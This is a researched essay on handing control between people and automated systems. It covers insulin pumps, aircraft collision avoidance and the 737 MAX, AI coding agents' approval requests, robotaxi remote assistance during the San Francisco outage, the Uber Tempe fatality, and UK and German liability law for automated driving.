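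Several preset conditions ended the automatic mode. For example, the pump returned control if glucose stayed above 300 milligrams per deciliter for an hour, or if the user didn't respond after the pump had run at its maximum rate for four hours. Each rule was sensible by itself, because persistently high glucose might mean a faulty sensor or a blocked tube. But a person whose glucose was hard to control would get more handovers than others, sometimes in the middle of the night.

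Cari Berget, Laurel Messer and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults who started using the pump at a clinic in Colorado. They reported in 2020 that users spent about 66 percent of the time in automatic mode in the first month and 51 percent in the sixth. By then, 28 of the 92 had largely stopped using automatic mode. They complained about the finger-prick checks, the number of alarms and the time it took to keep the system working.

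The study had no comparison group, and it can't separate the effect of handovers from that of the finger-pricks. It still suggests a risk that designers can miss if they judge each handover separately. A rule that makes one night safer may lead the user to turn the automation off for good, which removes its protection on all later nights. Medtronic designed its next pump, the 780G, to leave automatic mode less often.

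Frequent switching can also make people worse at the task. In a 1995 experiment that Inagaki describes, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and people performed worse when the cycles were too short.

### Comparing the cost of mistakes

Designers can decide who should respond to a failure by comparing the mistakes that each would make. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, base the comparison on the probability of a failure, how often the person and the machine would each miss one or respond to a false one, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of each check is

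*pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

where *p* is the probability of a failure, *m* the probability of missing it, *M* the cost of a miss, *f* the probability of responding when nothing is wrong, and *F* the cost of doing so. The designer works this out for the person and for the machine, and picks whichever has the lower cost.

Suppose a miss costs 1,000 units and a false response costs 10. The person misses 20 percent of failures and responds falsely at one check in 1,000. The machine misses only 1 percent, but it responds falsely at one check in 100. If there is a failure at one check in 1,000, the costs are:

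- **Person:** 0.001 × 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.21
- **Machine:** 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.11

The machine should respond. But if failures are ten times rarer, the person's expected loss falls to 0.03 and the machine's only to 0.10, because most of the machine's loss comes from false responses. The person is then the better choice despite missing a fifth of the failures. With these figures, their expected losses are equal when failures occur at about one check in 2,100.

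The calculation is useful mainly because designers have to state their assumptions to do it. The assumption that most needs checking is the person's miss rate. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, so a designer can't apply the 20 percent from a busy test session to a machine that fails once a year.

The designer may also be able to choose between having the machine warn the person and having it act. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a car whose driver hasn't braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. Say the computer recognizes the danger 98 percent of the time and recognizes that the driver isn't braking 99 percent of the time, and the driver responds to a warning in time on 80 percent of occasions. The probabilities of avoiding a crash are:

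- **Warning:** 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.78
- **Automatic braking:** 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97

Automatic braking always does at least as well on this measure, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. But when the computer falsely detects a danger, a warning only irritates the driver, while hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines sometimes need the power to take control without being asked, even in a system designed around the person.

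Whether the pilot or the computer should decide can change within seconds. If an engine fails as an airliner accelerates down the runway, the pilot should abort the takeoff if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is above. The pilot has only a second or two to recognize the failure, decide and start to act. Inagaki calculated the expected losses and found that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1, and that the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances. A display reading "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would spare the pilot from interpreting the alert, but in experiments this alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between the pilot and the computer.

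### When the person and the machine disagree

Sometimes a person and a machine act in opposite directions. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya when the pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He still wanted to land and pushed the nose down, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise the nose. As Inagaki explains, the system treated the pilot's push as a disturbance to cancel out. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Airbus had already offered a modification that would make the autopilot disconnect if the pilot pushed hard enough, but the airline hadn't yet installed it on that aircraft.

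The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, supports giving the machine priority in some emergencies. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had shut down part of his alarm system and the main telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

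Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on board the two aircraft, known as TCAS, gave the Tupolev's crew an instruction to climb and the 757's crew an instruction to descend. The systems exchange signals to make sure that the two instructions are opposite. The 757's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended until they collided, 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

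Sheridan and Nadler list the Überlingen accident as a pilot's decision to follow air traffic control rather than TCAS. German investigators also found that the rules on which to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now tell pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS can be wrong, and it occasionally gives unnecessary instructions. But it has more recent information than the controller's radar, and pilots are supposed to respond within five seconds, which leaves no time for discussion. TCAS also coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, so a crew that uses its own judgment can defeat the other crew's correct response. The accident supports deciding in advance which instruction takes priority, and choosing the machine's when it coordinates both sides and only seconds remain.

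The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes support limiting the machine's authority. A system called MCAS automatically lowered the MAX's nose if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave false readings soon after takeoff from Jakarta. MCAS lowered the nose, the captain raised it with a switch, and a few seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before giving the controls to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

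The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit suggested switching off the motor that moved the tail, and they completed the flight. The crew could overrule the machine, but only if they recognized the problem. In March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the motor on again, and MCAS lowered the nose once more. The crash killed 157 people.

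Before the MAX returned to service, American regulators required Boeing to have the MCAS software compare two sensors and do nothing if they disagree. It can now act only once each time both sensors show the nose too high, and never too strongly for the pilot to counter by pulling back on the controls. These changes amount to a general rule that a machine acting against a person should confirm its information independently and give way if the person keeps opposing it. A pilot making the same correction 20 times is strong evidence that the machine's reading is wrong.

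The two rules are compatible because TCAS and MCAS work differently. TCAS announces a maneuver and leaves the flying to the pilots, who have trained with it. MCAS moved the tail without announcing it, and most pilots had never heard of the system. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that manufacturers apply a consistent design philosophy and justify any departures from it. Pilots had particular reason not to expect a system like MCAS because Boeing had traditionally left them the final say.

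Drivers also seem to care about the kind of conflict they have with the system. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, even though it prevented more crashes than a warning did. One compromise is to make the steering wheel stiffer, so that a confident driver can still change lanes.

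*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) asks how long automation should wait before taking control and calls for clear policies on who has authority. *How to make automation a good solution to the current problems* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2019), a position paper presented by Eurocontrol, adds that designers have to plan transfers of control because training can't make up for a bad design.

### How often AI agents ask and users interrupt

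An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Programmers who use one face the same choice as Dekker and Woods's controllers, usually with less at stake. They can approve each action in advance, or let the agent work and step in if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, divided the work in late 2025 and early 2026.

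By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop.

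Anthropic thinks that experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. That fits the figures, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users also interrupt for reasons other than preventing a failure. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, while 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Some users had got enough help to continue alone.

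Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches, while requests for approval made up 11 percent. In most of these stops, therefore, the agent consults the user and then carries on, rather than handing over the work. Anthropic can't tell whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Its Claude models also classified the reasons and tasks, and software is easier to check than most work.

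Constant approval requests have the same weakness as an alarm with a low threshold. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93 percent of permission requests. The programmer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, and that Anthropic's "auto mode", which removes most of those clicks, is better.

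The 93 percent figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading, though. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user might approve 99.9 percent of all requests. To find out whether approval protects anybody, researchers would have to measure what share of the dangerous requests users refuse.

A company could instead require an agent to stop only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Stopping before each of those would interrupt somebody about once in 125 actions. The agent's software would have to detect such actions reliably and would need its own threshold for doubtful cases.

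## How many machines can one person supervise?

An AI agent that stops once in 125 actions hardly disturbs someone who supervises only that agent, but a person supervising 50 such agents gets 50 times as many interruptions, some of them at the same time. A company saves little on labor if every machine needs its own supervisor, so the number of machines per person often determines whether automation pays for itself.

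### A simple estimate

Neglect time is how long a machine can run before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long each episode of attention takes. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a study of the control of several drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell define neglect time as the expected time before performance drops below a chosen threshold. The threshold matters because someone who accepts idle machines can supervise more of them.

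Suppose a laundromat's washing machines run for 45 minutes, and the attendant needs 3 minutes to empty and refill each one. Every machine then has a cycle of 48 minutes, 3 of which need her, so she can keep 48/3 = 16 machines going. In general,

number of machines = (neglect time + interaction time)/interaction time = neglect time/interaction time + 1

The extra one is the machine she is attending to while the others run. Researchers call the result fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy, but the formula depends just as much on the time the person spends on each machine. The attendant could manage 31 machines if they ran for 90 minutes, or if she halved her own 3 minutes. A clearer screen can therefore increase fan-out as much as a more capable machine can. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes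 in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats interface design as one of the factors that determine how long a person can leave a robot alone.

The estimate is an upper limit, because with 16 machines the attendant never gets a break, and the schedule works only if the machines finish neatly one after another.

### What waiting does to the estimate

Drones don't take turns. Suppose each one flies for ten minutes on average before it needs one minute of attention, so the simple estimate is 11. If both times vary randomly (following exponential distributions), queueing theory gives these averages for one supervisor:

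| Drones | Wait before she gets to a drone | Share of her time in use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 seconds | 44% |
| 8 | 1 minute 5 seconds | 66% |
| 11 | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 84% |
| 15 | 4 minutes 34 seconds | 96% |

With 11 drones, each waits more than two minutes for one minute of help, even though the supervisor is idle a sixth of the time. That delay can be acceptable if a drone circles safely while it waits, since it loses only time, but a drone flying toward a hazard may reach it before the supervisor responds.

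Cummings and Mitchell added such waits to the formula:

number of machines = neglect time/(interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They counted three kinds of waiting. A drone may wait while the supervisor deals with other drones, while she works out what it is doing, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. If the waits in the example total 90 seconds, the estimate falls from 11 drones to 10/2.5 + 1 = 5.

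In a simulation of identical, independent drones, the formula predicted a capacity up to 67 percent lower than it would be without waiting. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Capacity was still 36 percent lower even when the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, which should have kept the queues short.

The formula simplifies by treating all waiting alike. A supervisor can help one drone while another queues, but not while she is trying to understand a new case. If she needs 40 seconds to understand each case before the minute of useful work begins, her interaction time is 100 seconds, and the basic formula gives 600/100 + 1 = 7 drones, even if none of them has to queue. Queue length also depends on the number of drones, so a designer can't measure it with three and assume it will be the same with ten.

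### When machines ask together

Queues are much shorter when many supervisors share the work. When one person supervises 8 of these drones, each drone waits about a minute. If 70 people share 560 drones, the ratio is the same but the average wait is well under a second, because somebody is nearly always free.

This works only if the machines need help at unrelated times. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption explicitly in their work on teams of robots, which perform independent tasks. Suppose bad weather affects all 560 drones at once and cuts their neglect time from ten minutes to two. The 70 supervisors can still handle only 70 requests a minute, so each drone gets help once every eight minutes. It flies for two of those minutes, waits for five and receives attention for one. At any moment about 350 drones are waiting, and the company would need 187 supervisors to keep up,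 even by the simple estimate.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo on Saturday, December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without electricity at one point. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

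According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

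The delay also affected emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers who wanted cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

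News reports often get the number of cars wrong. Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first declined to give the figure. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counted the stops as cars and reported more than 1,500 of them, but The Voice of San Francisco pointed out that some cars stopped more than once. The total also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and more than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times.

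The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the great majority of crossings went well. But one event caused so many requests within a few hours that they overwhelmed the assistants. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. An assistant who deals with one car at a time can't easily do that. The outage also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

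Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is partly right, but the software decided when a car should ask for help, and Waymo's main remedy was to change that software. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals surge. It can also mark an area as blacked out, and its director of product management said cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the estimate's terms, Waymo lengthened the cars' neglect time. It told the city it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

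That should help in the next power cut, but other events can also affect a whole fleet. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront, and Waymos again blocked intersections. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery in the gridlock and that tow trucks couldn't reach them. More remote assistants could not have moved a car with a flat battery. Koopman worries more about an earthquake, and he told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should require some proof that companies could handle one.

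### Who helps driverless cars

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. The replies came from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Five of them, all of which carry passengers, gave these details:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | About 70 on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars |
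| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Several US centers, number not given |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | One center in Las Vegas, number not given |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | One center in Michigan, "a relatively small number" |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car a short way, drive it as a last resort | Centers in Austin and Palo Alto, number not given |

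Tesla's staff can take direct control only when a car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour. The other companies say their staff don't drive the cars. Waymo has a tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

Staff can serve many more cars by advising them than by driving them. Someone driving a car can do nothing else until it is out of trouble. An adviser at Waymo usually spends seconds on a request and then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next one. Advisers don't watch the cars between requests (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026), so a car that fails to recognize a problem may get no help from them.

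Waymo keeps its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, but its published figures work out to about 43 cars per person on duty. The number on the road must be lower, since some cars are always parked or charging. If all the cars were driving and each request took 30 seconds, assistants working without pause could handle at most one request per car every 21 minutes. Nobody outside the company can tell how close it comes to that limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo did say that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anybody answers, so even a count of requests would overstate the staff's work.

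The companies stress that the car may reject advice, and Aurora says a truck that gets no answer will make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. But advice can still do harm. Markey's office cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo relied on wrong information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. An assistant with a long queue has less time to look carefully, so hiring too few people could make answers worse as well as slower.

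Zoox sensibly monitors how busy its staff are and can offer passengers fewer cars to keep the staff from being overloaded. NATS limited departures for much the same reason when its flight-planning computers failed. But Zoox has to reduce the number of cars on offer before requests for help start to queue, because cars already on the road will still need help.

### One controller, several airports

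Air traffic engineers face the same question at small airports, where a controller may handle only a few flights an hour. In a remote tower, cameras at the airport send pictures to a controller somewhere else. In 2015, controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, began directing traffic at Örnsköldsvik's airport this way. The next step is for one controller to handle two or three airports at once.

In 2016 the Irish Aviation Authority tested having one controller in Dublin handle real air traffic at both Cork and Shannon. Wen-Chin Li, Peter Kearney and colleagues recorded controllers' eye movements in 32 scenarios and reported in *How much is too much on monitoring tasks?* (2018) that one person could serve two airports with the help of new displays and steerable cameras. In later European simulations, single controllers managed three small airports.

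These results apply to light traffic. If each airport has four flights an hour and each flight needs five minutes of attention, an airport is busy a third of the time. If the flights are unrelated, two airports will both be busy 11 percent of the time. With three airports, at least two will be busy at the same time 26 percent of the time. The controller can often prevent the overlap by keeping one aircraft on the ground for a few minutes. Waymo's assistants could not delay cars that were already standing at dark intersections. The controller also follows the traffic continuously, so she doesn't have to learn the whole situation anew for each flight.

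But the controller has to remember which airport she is dealing with. Two runways may look alike on her screens while the wind and weather differ, and an instruction meant for one airport could reach a pilot at the other. Trials with a modest number of flights can't establish how often that would happen over years of service, or how she would cope with an emergency at one airport while an aircraft was landing at another. Neighboring airports also share storms, so they may be busiest and most difficult to manage at the same time. A center that relies on one controller for three airports therefore needs a second controller close by who already knows enough about the traffic to take over one or two of them within minutes.

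## Who is responsible when a handover fails?

Suppose the controller with three airports asks for help, her colleague takes over one of them a minute too late, and two aircraft collide. "Who was responsible?" could mean who caused the collision, who had the authority to prevent it, who was able to prevent it, or who is legally liable. The answers may differ. Both controllers and the manager who planned their shifts may have helped cause the collision. Both controllers had the authority to stop an aircraft, but perhaps neither had a screen that showed the danger in time. A court might still convict one of them, or make their employer pay.

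People often have authority they cannot use well. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American government statement that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a computer recommends has control over the weapon but exercises little judgment. The Patriot crew that accepted a wrong recommendation in 2003 was in much the same position.

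Someone who did nothing wrong can also be liable. In Germany, the keeper of a car generally has to pay for injuries it causes, even if somebody else was driving. That is reasonable for compensation, because keepers must have insurance, but punishment should depend on what a person could have done.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person supervising an automatic system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation but harms that person. The title compares the supervisor to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

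The argument is partly about what counts as a failure. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't recover, no part of the machine has failed under these standards, and only the pilot can be blamed.

Elish found this pattern in the coverage of two accidents. Two weeks after Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a headline. The operators had shut off pumps that they should have left running, but they had to infer the cooling water level from a misleading reading, and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks. After the final report on Air France 447, CNN led with the pilots' confusion. It mentioned only later in the story that Airbus already knew about the icing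 problem and had begun replacing the speed probes, though not yet on that aircraft.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the story became public. Elish therefore expects operators to be blamed mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which they seem to have had a chance to act.

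She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also writes about public perception rather than legal liability, and the official investigations of both accidents did describe design faults. But first impressions can influence prosecutors and juries, and may persuade injured operators that they have no claim.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms that help governments make decisions, for example by predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, 14 stress that people can use their own judgment, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these safeguards, and that requiring oversight therefore does harm, because it makes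 a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and leaves a junior employee to answer for its mistakes.

In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had also said the software was wrong about 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the software companies bear more of the responsibility, because they chose to put such a tool into use.

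He also criticizes a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer's risk score as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But courts have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and when a score does change one, the judge can use her discretion to correct its errors only if she can recognize them.

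Green's evidence is strongest for tools whose mistakes are hard to see. He also cites a study of a child welfare program in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so his evidence doesn't show that supervision is always useless. A supervisor who catches a third of failures still prevents some harm, but a manager who assumes the supervisor will catch nearly all of them may approve a bad tool. Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned supervision works, and get public approval before using it.

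### Why name anyone?

The best reply to Elish and Green is that unless one person is named as responsible, everyone involved can point to somebody else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. Someone who knows she will have to answer for a system has a reason to demand better displays, keep records and refuse to start if something is wrong. A captain can refuse to take off in an aircraft she considers unsafe, and the airline then has to repair it or find another. Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way.

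Holding one person responsible works for an aircraft captain because her authority begins before the flight, but it works much less well for an employee who can only press a brake in the last few seconds. To keep an institution answerable, the law has to name somebody who can change the system or stop its use, usually a senior manager or the company itself. The supervisor should still answer for her own part if she could reasonably have performed it.

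### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

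| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | It predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | It assumed the object would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | It predicted no movement, or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | The same |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | It planned to steer around the object |
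| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | It recognized an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez began to turn the wheel |

The system had plenty of time to detect Herzberg but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Each time the system reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't use her movement to predict her path.

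Uber had also designed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency before it could brake hard, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking. It didn't alert the operator during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though a slower impact would do less harm. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 meters per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 miles per hour to about 18, if the brakes had reached that strength immediately.

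The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

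Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. A camera in the car showed that she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

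Uber had good reason to expect inattention. In the about ten months before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. After the crash, it brought the second person back and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away.

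The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. These findings don't settle liability, because the NTSB doesn't assign blame and American law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages.

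In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Meyer (2019) reported in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*. The prosecutor gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

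| | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Part in causing the death | Didn't watch the road | Held back the braking, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second operator |
| Authority | Could take control at any moment | Chose the design, the staffing and the route |
| Ability to prevent it | Two to four seconds, with no useful warning | Months in which to change the system |
| Liability | A criminal conviction | A settlement, but no criminal charge |

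The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had real control, and a prosecutor could fairly say that she had "one job and one job only". But experiments had long shown that people do this job badly, and Uber had removed several safeguards that might have made up for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Uber could fit a camera in every car, but Vasquez could only try to stay alert through a night shift. Her conviction is defensible, much more so than the failure to publish any reason for clearing Uber.

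### Drivers in Britain, Germany and China

The usual scale of driving automation is a poor guide to liability. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, suggests that drivers are fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2, share responsibility at Level 3 and have none for the driving at Levels 4 and 5. He also points out that the scale does not specify what should happen when a Level 3 driver ignores a takeover request. Lawmakers have had to decide that.

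Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a role called the user-in-charge, a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but isn't doing so because an approved self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offense if the car speeds or drives dangerously. Instead, each approved car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives and is named on a public register, as the law firm SHMA explains. A car that needs no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it.

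The immunity ends if the car requests a takeover and the user hasn't taken control by the end of the time allowed. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also treats her as the driver for other purposes, so she still has to make sure the car is insured and roadworthy. If the government withdraws its approval of the car, the Act still protects a user who was relying on that approval.

The Act requires the car to give the user a request to take over that she can perceive, with enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to handle a failure to respond. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the official approval must specify how she can switch the feature on and off and where it may operate. But the Act doesn't specify how long "enough time" is, so much depends on the detailed requirements. Its main provisions did not take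 effect when Parliament passed it, and the government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would not have protected Vasquez, because a car counts as self-driving under the Act only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road in order to step in. This test is sensible because it prevents a company from calling a car self-driving while leaving a person to catch its mistakes. But the law still places most of the responsibility on drivers of Level 2 cars, even though their task is the hardest for people to keep up.

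German law gives the person at the wheel less protection. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, someone who switches on a highly automated driving function remains the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals her to. She must also take over when she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist.

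A driver who is legally reading her email could therefore be at fault for missing something obvious. She would probably be expected to notice a loud bang or thick smoke, but it is less clear whether she should notice that the lane markings have disappeared. The law requires the car to request a takeover with "sufficient" time in reserve, but the ten-second minimum is set in the United Nations rules. The law also requires the car to record when control changes hands and when it asks the driver to take over, which helps to settle disputes afterward. If somebody is injured, the driver is liable unless she can show that she wasn't at fault, so that record may be her best defense.

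Since 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who can switch off a vehicle or approve a maneuver from a distance. The vehicle has to signal when it needs a decision, supply the information for it, and reach a safe state by itself if necessary. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. She is farther from the road than a Level 3 driver, but the law gives her a job she is much more likely to do well.

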